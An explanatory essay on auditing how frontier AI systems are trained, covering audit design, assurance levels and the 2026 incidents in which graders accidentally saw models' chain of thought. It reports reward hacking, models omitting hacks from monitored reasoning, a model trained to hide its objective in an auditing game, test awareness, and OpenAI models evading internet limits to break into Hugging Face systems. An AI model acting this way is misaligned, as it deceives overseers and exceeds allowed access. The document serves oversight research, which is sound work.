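# Audits and Scorecards of How AI Systems Are Built and Trained, and Why They Are Rare

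## What it means to audit or score the way an AI system is built

In a process audit, people from outside an AI company examine how it built, trained and approved a system. A scorecard is a published set of marks that compares several developers on a fixed set of indicators. A typical indicator is whether a developer discloses where its training data came from. Both are useful to customers, investors, insurers and governments, because using an AI system reveals almost nothing about how it was made, and most of the people who know work for the company that sells it.

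The debate over such checks is mostly about frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and translating, whereas older systems each did one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that, except for a few very open developers, the public and policymakers know little about how companies make, test and deploy the most advanced models.

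### From raw data to release

Development starts with data. Staff and contractors gather a huge number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, and filter out material they do not want the model to learn from. Outsiders cannot see whether the data includes questions from a well-known test. If it does, a high score on that test may reflect memory more than skill. Researchers call this contamination, and it is one reason published test scores are a weaker guide to ability than they appear.

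The next stage is pretraining. The model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total number of calculations is called the model's training compute, which outsiders can only estimate unless the developer publishes it.

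Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which the developer then refines. Much of the refinement is reinforcement learning: the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics, the grader may compare the answer with the right one, while for open-ended writing its scores usually derive from human preferences. Developers also train many current models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Outsiders cannot see what the grader rewarded at this stage. If it checked only that code passed certain tests, it also rewarded code that passed them by a trick.

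Developers typically alternate between training and testing a model until the results meet their specifications. They publish some of these results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding.

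Somebody then has to decide whether to release the model. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The evidence of whether managers followed the policy when a launch date was close is in meeting minutes, emails and the memories of staff. Public release may not be the first use that matters, since companies also deploy models internally, where outsiders have even less visibility.

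The system that customers use consists of one or more models together with an interface, filters and tools such as web search. Developers keep changing all of these after release, often without changing the product name, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the current version is the one that the published tests describe. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors a chance to reassess them.

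There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone break it, so full publication is an unlikely remedy. An audit is meant to let a few trusted outsiders see the confidential material and publish a conclusion that everyone else can rely on.

### Four words for checking

People use "evaluation", "verification", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, often interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues separate them. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Assessment covers work that involves either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements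 are accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

Suppose a developer announces that it trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A journalist reports the figure, and the maker of a scorecard gives the developer a mark for disclosing it. Both have repeated the claim without checking it, so readers learn that the developer disclosed a number but not whether the number is right.

Someone can check a developer's claim about training compute with a simple calculation. Training compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the peak operations per second of each chip, the share of that peak achieved in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. With 20,000 chips, 10¹⁵ operations per second, 40 per cent of peak and 90 days, the result is about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is consistent with the claim. If the developer also supplied the chip count and the dates, the check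 shows only that its statements agree with one another.

Auditors would go to the records behind the figure. The private evidence listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes logs of how the company allocated its computing power, records of training runs, hardware configurations, access controls, and a reconciliation of the compute the company declared with the compute its machines logged. The auditors would interview the engineers who ran the job. They would also ask what the total leaves out, such as the reinforcement learning that followed pretraining, or a second model whose outputs served as training data for this one. Omissions are hard to rule out because it is much easier to confirm that a record is accurate than that no record is missing. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem.

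Finally the auditors would compare what they found with their audit criteria, the written standards, laws or commitments against which they judge. In this case that might be a legal rule on how to count compute. Their report would give a conclusion and indicate how much confidence it deserves, which auditors call assurance. (An evaluation of the same model would be another exercise altogether, for instance measuring how well it finds security holes in software.)

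An audit's value depends heavily on its criteria, because a developer can pass by keeping weak promises. If a company says only that it thought about safety before launch, an auditor can confirm this, but the public is hardly better off. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and want auditors to apply outside standards and good industry practice alongside a company's own claims.

### Process and product, insiders and outsiders

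A process audit differs from a test of the finished model, though journalists and companies use the word "audit" for both. The best-known early outside audit in the field was a product test. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined three commercial programs that classified faces by gender, and found near-perfect results for lighter-skinned men and error rates as high as 33 per cent for darker-skinned women. Such a test requires only submitting photographs and reading the answers. It can show that a product fails and for whom, but not whether the training data caused the failure or whether the company had noticed it and shipped the product anyway. A process audit would address those questions, but it is a poor substitute for testing, because a company can follow all of its procedures and still release a faulty model.

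It also matters who does the examining. Internal auditors work for the developer and can read the training data, question the engineers and object before launch, but they answer to the management whose decisions they review. Outsiders have usually had to work from a model's outputs after its public release. A third party, in the strict sense, is a person or body that is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result. Few of the outside groups that assess frontier models fully meet that definition, because they depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes on their money.

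A scorecard covers more companies than an audit but examines each in less depth. An audit typically covers one developer and relies on private evidence, so it needs the developer's consent or a law that compels it. Scorecard makers work mostly from public documents, so they can grade many companies at once, including unwilling ones. This lets readers compare companies and can embarrass those that lag behind their competitors. But a mark often reflects what a developer has written about its practices, so a careless company with a good policy team may score better than a careful one that publishes little.

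### Where the idea came from

Developers were asked to document AI systems before anyone audited how they were built. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) noted that every electronic component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and test results, and proposed something similar for datasets. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and whether the people in it consented. The paper stated that a datasheet was not meant as proof of a dataset's composition. In the same year, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), proposed a record of one or two pages for each released model, a precursor of today's system cards. It emphasized how well a model performs for different groups of people. It conceded that details about training data "may not be possible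 to provide in practice", and it did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Both kinds of document were accounts that developers wrote about their own work, and details of the process were optional. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), a survey of public datasets, found that the sections on a dataset's uses were the most complete and those on collection and processing the least.

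Auditing in the proper sense entered the discussion in 2020, when Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed an internal audit with five stages in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. In scoping, the auditors settle what the product is for and which principles it must satisfy. In mapping, they record who works on it and start to list the ways it could fail. Then they collect the documents, and may have to make the team write any that are missing. Next they test the product, and finally they reflect on the results. Raji and colleagues based the audit on the paperwork of other industries, such as the design history file in which makers of medical devices must document each step of development. They described the work of auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and thought that it should sometimes end with a company abandoning a product.

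Their auditors were still employees, but in April 2020 *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) considered outside ones. The report, whose dozens of authors included staff of OpenAI and Google, complained that nobody outside AI companies could check the ethical principles they had published. It observed that air passengers rely on laws, norms and institutions rather than a manufacturer's publicity about safety, although recent crashes had shown that these safeguards can also fail. The first of its ten recommendations was a task force to work out how to conduct and fund third-party audits of AI. Another asked standards bodies to develop requirements for audit trails, which are records of development and deployment that would let someone later trace the causes of an accident. The report also asked at least one laboratory to measure the computing power behind a single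 project in great detail. It acknowledged that there were no established techniques yet for auditing AI systems.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The research organisation METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic using some non-public information. Academics and campaigners have built scorecards. The average score on one of them, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on training data and compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that frontier auditing, which they define as including deep access to a company's private records, did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, like any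 other user.

AI auditing became a political issue in 2026. By September there were state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans, which the Center for Democracy and Technology described in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warned that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In December, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. Agreeing to hire an auditor is also a smaller commitment than agreeing to give one access to training records.

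Outsiders routinely inspect financial accounts, aircraft and food, even though firms in those industries also have trade secrets and dislike the expense. It is odd, by comparison, that the training of AI models mostly goes uninspected, more than six years after employees of the leading developers helped write a report on how such inspections should work.

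## Training faults that tests of the finished model can miss

Inspecting a model's training is worthwhile only if training can go wrong in ways that tests of the finished model would miss. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed what may be such a fault. During reinforcement learning, some of their graders had received the model's chain of thought along with its answer, so training could reward or penalise what the model wrote while it reasoned. The companies had not intended this, and Anthropic's largest error affected at least three models.

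### Why a grader should not see the reasoning

A coding model that cannot get a program to work sometimes rewrites the test so that the broken program passes. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut the developer did not want. It can be hard to spot in the code, but models often write out the plan in their chain of thought. For *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the records of a more advanced model during its training. GPT-4o was much better at catching reward hacking when it could read the model's reasoning than when it had only the actions and outputs.

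Suppose the grader can also read the model's reasoning, and gives a low score to an attempt in which the model writes that it will fake the test. The model can then raise its score by cheating less, or by cheating as before and leaving the plan out of its reasoning. If the cheating itself earns points, the second option raises the score more. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then report fewer problems, and the developer could mistake this for better behavior.

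In a small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features that tend to accompany hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less.

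If the telltale features track hacks accurately, these percentages together imply that for every 100 hacks at the start of the run, there were 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining.

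But we cannot tell from this one small run how strong the effect would be in a large run where most graders never see the reasoning, as was the case at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a report on the dangers of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed the company's largest error. In about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task), the code that computes rewards could see the model's chain of thought. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the same problem.

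A few months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had amended the system card of an older model, Opus 4.5, to clarify that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". Customers could not check whether the practice still held for later models, and for some time Anthropic did not know that it had lapsed. The company was already checking its training tasks before use for opportunities to cheat and for mismatches between instructions and rewards. These checks found many faults, but Anthropic has not measured how many they miss.

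Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, describes the error as one of several in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It cites a separate and much smaller accident with Opus 4.6, which exposed the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. Readers commenting on the piece added the later models Opus 4.7, with 7.8 per cent of episodes affected, and Opus 4.8, with far fewer.

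Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. One worrying result came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to carry out a secret side task without giving itself away. The success rate in cases with long reasoning rose from about 0 to about 3.8 per cent. But Mythos Preview is also far more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the rise even if the error had no effect. Exposure fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and according to one of the commenters, this made no significant difference to success on the same test. That is more reassuring, because a large effect should have shown up there, although the two models presumably differ in other ways.

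OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when graders can see a model's reasoning. It ran the system over past training runs and found that this had happened with models including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of episodes. These details come from Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's own analysis. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft of that analysis before publishing it.

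The news undercut Redwood Research's post about Anthropic, which had applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping this kind of pressure off its models' reasoning. The praise was reasonable given what an outsider could know, because OpenAI's models wrote quite openly about intending to misbehave and Redwood had heard that people at the company were putting a lot of effort into the matter. Specialists paying close attention to this question had still looked at the models' behaviour and drawn the wrong conclusion about their training. The fault had either changed the models too little to notice or changed something that nobody was looking for.

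### How many episodes an auditor would have to read

Redwood thinks that Anthropic's 8 per cent error should have been cheap to catch. Its suggestion is that somebody read 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If a fault affects a share *p* of all episodes, one random pick misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent picks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty episode is therefore

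1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, *n* has to be ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when the fault is rare. The required *n* differs greatly among the three accidents.

| Accident | Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
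| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic, smaller error in Opus 4.6 | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The last row shows the auditor's best case, because 0.01 per cent is the upper limit for that error. An afternoon's reading would almost certainly have exposed the 8 per cent fault, but a human reader with no idea where to look has no realistic chance of finding the smaller one. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough for a process that caught most such faults before training. It admits to speculating wildly about what went on inside Anthropic, so these estimates of staff time are guesses, but the probabilities don't depend on them.

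They depend on the checker recognising the fault. A saved transcript of an episode may well contain the reasoning whether or not the grader saw it, so the checker has to read the grader's input. The checker also has to know that the reasoning does not belong there, and Redwood suspects that some of Anthropic's staff may not have known this. If the checker notices only half of the faulty episodes, the effect is the same as if the fault were half as common. At 8 per cent this hardly matters, since 100 episodes still give a 98 per cent chance of catching the fault, but for the smaller error the number of episodes needed doubles to 60,000.

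The formula also assumes that every episode in the run has the same chance of selection. Faults tend to cluster, which does no harm if the auditor draws at random from the whole run, but a batch chosen by the company could leave out the faulty episodes entirely. Anthropic's larger error was confined to three areas of work, so no sample of ordinary programming episodes, however large, would have contained it. Clustering can also help an auditor who has a good guess about where to look. If all the faulty episodes in the smaller accident had fallen in the last 1 per cent of training, the fault would have affected 1 in 100 episodes there, and about 300 random picks from that stretch would have given a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Redwood suggests that auditors pay special attention to the parts of training with the most influence on the model, such as the end.

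Software can make most of the reading unnecessary. Redwood describes a test in which a program changes only the chain of thought in randomly chosen episodes and has the grader score each episode again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the chain of thought is affecting the reward. The program could test far more episodes than anyone could read. The test would also distinguish a grader that only receives the chain of thought from one whose scores depend on it.

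Readers of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argued over that distinction. One thought the exposure harmless, because a grader that checks whether an office task is complete doesn't need the model's reasoning. Another replied that graders often work from a list of desired conduct, and that even a grader looking only for a completed task might mark down a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's report lends the reply some support, because the code that saw the reasoning sometimes included preference models, which do more than check an answer against a key. Changing the reasoning and rescoring would show which graders are affected by it, provided the changes are well chosen. A grader that penalises plans to cheat will appear unaffected if the program only rewords harmless sentences.

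### What OpenAI's evidence could rule out

OpenAI concluded that letting graders see the reasoning was unlikely to have caused substantial harm. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two "blind" graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. The company also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well the reasoning can be used to detect misconduct, and found it fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was again unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the much-discussed case.

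OpenAI also tested how much training of this kind it takes to change a model's reasoning. The amounts it tried did not alter the properties it studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. Its reviewer wrote that the analysis removed 80 per cent of the extra worry that the news would otherwise have caused, because it ruled out a large and easily measured effect. But it could not rule out a small effect on something rare and important. In Redwood's hypothetical example, GPT-5.4 Thinking writes in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes that it is seeking power for itself, and the grader scores those episodes lower. During training, the model stops writing such things, but the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stay the same.

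The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of episodes, so the incriminating ones would make up about 15 per million. (The review gives the share as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but 1.5 per cent of 0.1 per cent is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.) By the sampling formula, an auditor would have to read about 200,000 random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood also thinks it unlikely, and puts the chance that the accident suppressed this sort of statement at perhaps 3 per cent.

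Even then, if the model set out to do something damaging, its reasoning would probably still reveal it. But researchers would have missed early evidence that the model had goals its developer did not want, and later models trained partly on its outputs might inherit those goals.

It matters a great deal how much training it takes for weak pressure to have an effect, but OpenAI would not publish the size of its training run, which it treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The comparison of graders was too coarse to rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1 per cent of scores. On those figures, the pressure on the reasoning could have been equivalent to as much as 10¹³ × 1.5% × 1%, or 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any of the research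 on how quickly such training makes reasoning unreliable. OpenAI's experiments partly address this concern, but a model might stop mentioning unwelcome goals much sooner than it starts to sound more confident.

The verdict therefore depends on how far one trusts OpenAI. The analysis looks very reasonable to a reader who fills every gap in the company's favour, and somewhat weaker to one who counts only the published evidence, because in several places OpenAI's staff say that something is fine without showing why. Redwood Research calls the post "absolutely not convincing" for anyone who suspects that the company reported selectively. It made this assessment after OpenAI had added answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

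An auditor with access to the company's records could narrow the disagreement between these verdicts without publishing any secrets. The company knows the size of the run, has the transcripts, and knows the reasons that staff could not share. The auditor could also ask for a version of the experiments that targets rare, alarming statements, which Redwood would like to see.

Auditors should check for more than this one fault. Redwood warns that other causes of unreliable reasoning may matter more. Training a model's answers to look good can also change its reasoning, even if no grader reads the reasoning. Developers also train new models on text from old ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned early on from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The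 records of a single training run would not contain that history.

### Whether a finished model can give its training away

A reasonable argument against inspecting how a model was trained is that the effects of training are all stored in the model's weights, so a thorough enough examination of the finished model should reveal them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment on this question, an "auditing game" that Anthropic ran in 2025.

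One group of researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret defect, and four other teams tried to find it. The researchers invented 52 biases that the graders used in AI training might have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate or scoring answers lower if they recommend seeing a doctor. They trained the model on made-up documents, including news articles and research abstracts, that presented these biases as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new biases described to it during a conversation. It had picked up a general objective of doing whatever it believed graders would score highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit this when questioned.

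The four teams knew none of this. Three of them received the model and a representative sample of its training data. The fourth, like most outside evaluators, could only question the model. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain it and list any others with the same cause.

All three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth did not. According to Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the game, each successful team's breakthrough was finding the small set of documents about grader biases. A single researcher on the fastest team found them in 90 minutes with a tool that picks out concepts in a model's internal activity. The organisers were impressed at first, then discovered that an ordinary search of the training data for text about AI models with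 worrying behaviour worked equally well.

The model did give away some of what it was hiding, though. When auditors began its answer with a fake private note, it sometimes continued the note by writing that it should avoid mentioning the graders. In a follow-up study, the researchers had the model write both sides of a conversation. The text it wrote as the user revealed much more, and sometimes included questions directly about the cause of its behaviour. Neither method requires the training data, but the people who ran the follow-up already knew the secret, which makes revealing answers much easier to recognise.

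Marks and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about which methods work best, because only four teams took part, and they differed in size and experience. The game may also have been too easy for the teams with data, because a few documents described exactly what was wrong. It was unusually hard in other respects, because developers do not normally train a model to conceal its objective. The game is suggestive evidence that outsiders need training data, and rather poor evidence that they can do without it.

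Tests of behaviour are also weakened because models can often tell when they are being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. The news site Transformer reported in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* that Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity found signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts, although its written reasoning did not mention this. Nobody has shown that the accidental grading caused the omission. Sometimes the right test does not exist yet when a model is released. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally able to control what it writes in its chain of thought, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark that measures this came later.

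Training data might not have been enough to expose the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, either. In the auditing game, anyone who searched the data could find the cause in plain English. In the accidents, the software passed the model's chain of thought to the grader, and the tasks and answers in an affected episode can look entirely normal. To find the fault, an auditor would need the grader's inputs or permission to run the grader again.

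## How an audit of an AI developer is designed

An auditor can read a grader's inputs only if the developer agrees to hand them over, so much of an audit's value depends on terms that the two sides settle before it starts. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to work out those terms. Brundage, the lead author, is a former policy chief at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for such audits, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The institute runs pilots but is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI*. Some of his 47 co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would be natural candidates to carry out the audits.

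### From contract to expiry

The contract sets out the audit's scope and objectives and the auditor's responsibilities. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by an AI system; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harm that comes from people's interactions with a system, such as emotional dependence. They concentrate on harm traceable to a company's action or inaction, and leave out slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills that people no longer practise. A lead auditor is responsible for the whole audit and hires specialists where necessary, for instance in biological weapons. The auditors can widen the scope during the audit, because a narrow one would let a company technically meet its commitments while serious risks went unexamined.

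The auditors next need criteria, but nobody has yet written a set for frontier AI that is both generally accepted and detailed enough. Existing laws help only a little, since most of them require a developer to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents. Auditors therefore have to rely heavily on their own judgement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and thresholds for success in advance, as scientists do with clinical trials, to keep them from fitting the criteria to the results.

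The company then has to give the auditors access. Depending on the audit, they may need versions of a model without its safeguards, earlier versions saved during training, incident reports, board minutes, approval emails and interviews with staff. They may also sit in on meetings. To protect trade secrets, the auditors can work on the company's premises or on computers it controls, and divide the most sensitive material among themselves so that nobody sees all of it. If the company withholds something without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it.

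Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train a model to answer them. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of an arrangement that protects both sides. AVERI put unreleased questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, inside an encrypted computing environment where Google could not read the questions and AVERI could not copy the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of news in the field, reports two weaknesses: some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services were used to verify that the hardware was secure. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. The trial also tested only a finished model and did not involve any training records.

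Once access is settled, the auditors gather evidence. Suppose a company claims it followed its release procedure. The auditors would read the signed checklist and the log of objections, then ask the people named in them how the decision was actually made. They would repeat some of the company's safety tests to see whether the results match. They would also compare the statistical pattern of the audited model's outputs with that of the model customers use, to check whether the two models differ.

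Auditors begin the analysis by checking whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure, whether the conditions resemble real use, and whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities. They then have to combine test results, records and interviews into a judgement about the company, and there is no standard method for doing this. Brundage and colleagues hope that research will extend the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, to whole organisations. In the meantime, auditors should record their reasoning in enough detail for another team with the same access to repeat the main steps.

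The company sees a draft of the report before it is final and can correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to the conclusions. The auditors record its objections and how they dealt with them, and unresolved disputes go to arbitration. The company can also fix problems before publication. This is good for safety, but a favourable report may then describe a company that fixed its problems only recently, and the auditors should tell readers when this is the case.

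The final report gives the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and any recommendations. It also lists what the auditors left out or could not see, and why. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full text. The public may get only a summary written by the company, with a statement from the auditors that it is fair.

An audit's conclusions hold only while the facts behind them stay the same, so each report should name the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and should lapse or be reviewed again if one of them changes materially. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year and look at training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, while software monitors settings that can change within hours. The company is expected to warn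 the auditors of planned changes.

### Why the subject is the company

Auditors can assess a model correctly but still misjudge the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one.

The simplest mistake in designing an audit is to overlook a model. Developers keep many besides their flagship, including research versions and internal tools that may have wider permissions than the public product. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even the most careful audit of ChatGPT would not have covered those tests.

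An audit may no longer describe the system people use if the company changes the system's configuration, even when the model stays the same. For example, an auditor might test an assistant that cannot browse the web and find it safe. A month later, the company might turn browsing on, relax a filter, or start routing some users' questions to a cheaper model at busy times.

Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A chatbot may refuse to write a piece of malicious software, yet write every component of it for an agent program that divides the work into innocent-looking requests. An auditor who tested only the model could also judge a company too harshly, because strong controls may keep the risk low even when the model has alarming abilities.

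The last error concerns security. A developer may protect its public product with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the computers that store its model weights much more exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues, who think there are probably more cases.

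These are good reasons to audit companies, but the cheapest audits in the design still examine one system for a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such an audit can rule out only some abstraction errors.

### Four levels of assurance

Under the proposal, every audit would therefore carry a grade, its AI Assurance Level (AAL), to show how much the auditors had to take on trust. The grades differ partly in how much access auditors have to the model. With black-box access, auditors see only its outputs. Grey-box access lets them see some of its internals, and white-box access lets them see everything, including the weights. The table also includes red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

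| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access** | Black-box, plus the chain of thought; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Grey-box; samples of training and testing logs; some training data; compute and governance records; staff in several departments | White-box, for all models; all training data; safety-related internal messages; authority to examine any system or decision | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections of sites at short notice |
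| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; document review; a few interviews | Repetition of some company tests; extensive red-teaming; comparison of policy with practice | Automated monitoring of models and compute; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; several independent teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
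| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Cannot detect** | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supplies | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
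| **Estimated cost** | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Readiness, as seen in January 2026** | Achievable, with early pilots done | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, given prompt investment | Possibly late 2027, given prompt investment |

Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch lies. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. They still recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer, because it is better than relying on a company's own word and auditors can do it now. For the developers closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal.

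The cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty". AAL-3 and AAL-4 have the same estimate even though AAL-4 adds hardware tests and several independent teams, which shows how rough the figures are. Still, if a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, $1 million is at most 1 per cent of that.

The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, and no completed audit at that level appears to be on the public record as of early December 2026. The closest are two visits that Charnock and colleagues describe. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring internal AI agents, and staff of METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Both visits went deeper into a company than AAL-1 normally does, but they were much too short and narrow for AAL-2. The forecast may still have been correct, because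 it was about when such audits would be feasible if people invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

AAL-3 was forecast for early 2027 at the earliest. One requirement is now closer to being met, because Anthropic's chief executive has committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it on an ongoing basis, with access like that of employees. But AAL-3 also requires white-box access to every model and a full account of the company's computing power. A pilot of some parts in early 2027 is plausible, but a complete audit would be surprising, given that AAL-2 has yet to appear.

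### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer says of a new model, "We did not train on the chain of thought." The auditors would first have to settle what this means. It might mean that no grader received the model's reasoning, that no grader's score depended on it, or that nothing in training put pressure on it, directly or through the transcripts of older models. Suppose the auditors and the developer agree on the easiest version to check, which is that no grader received the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

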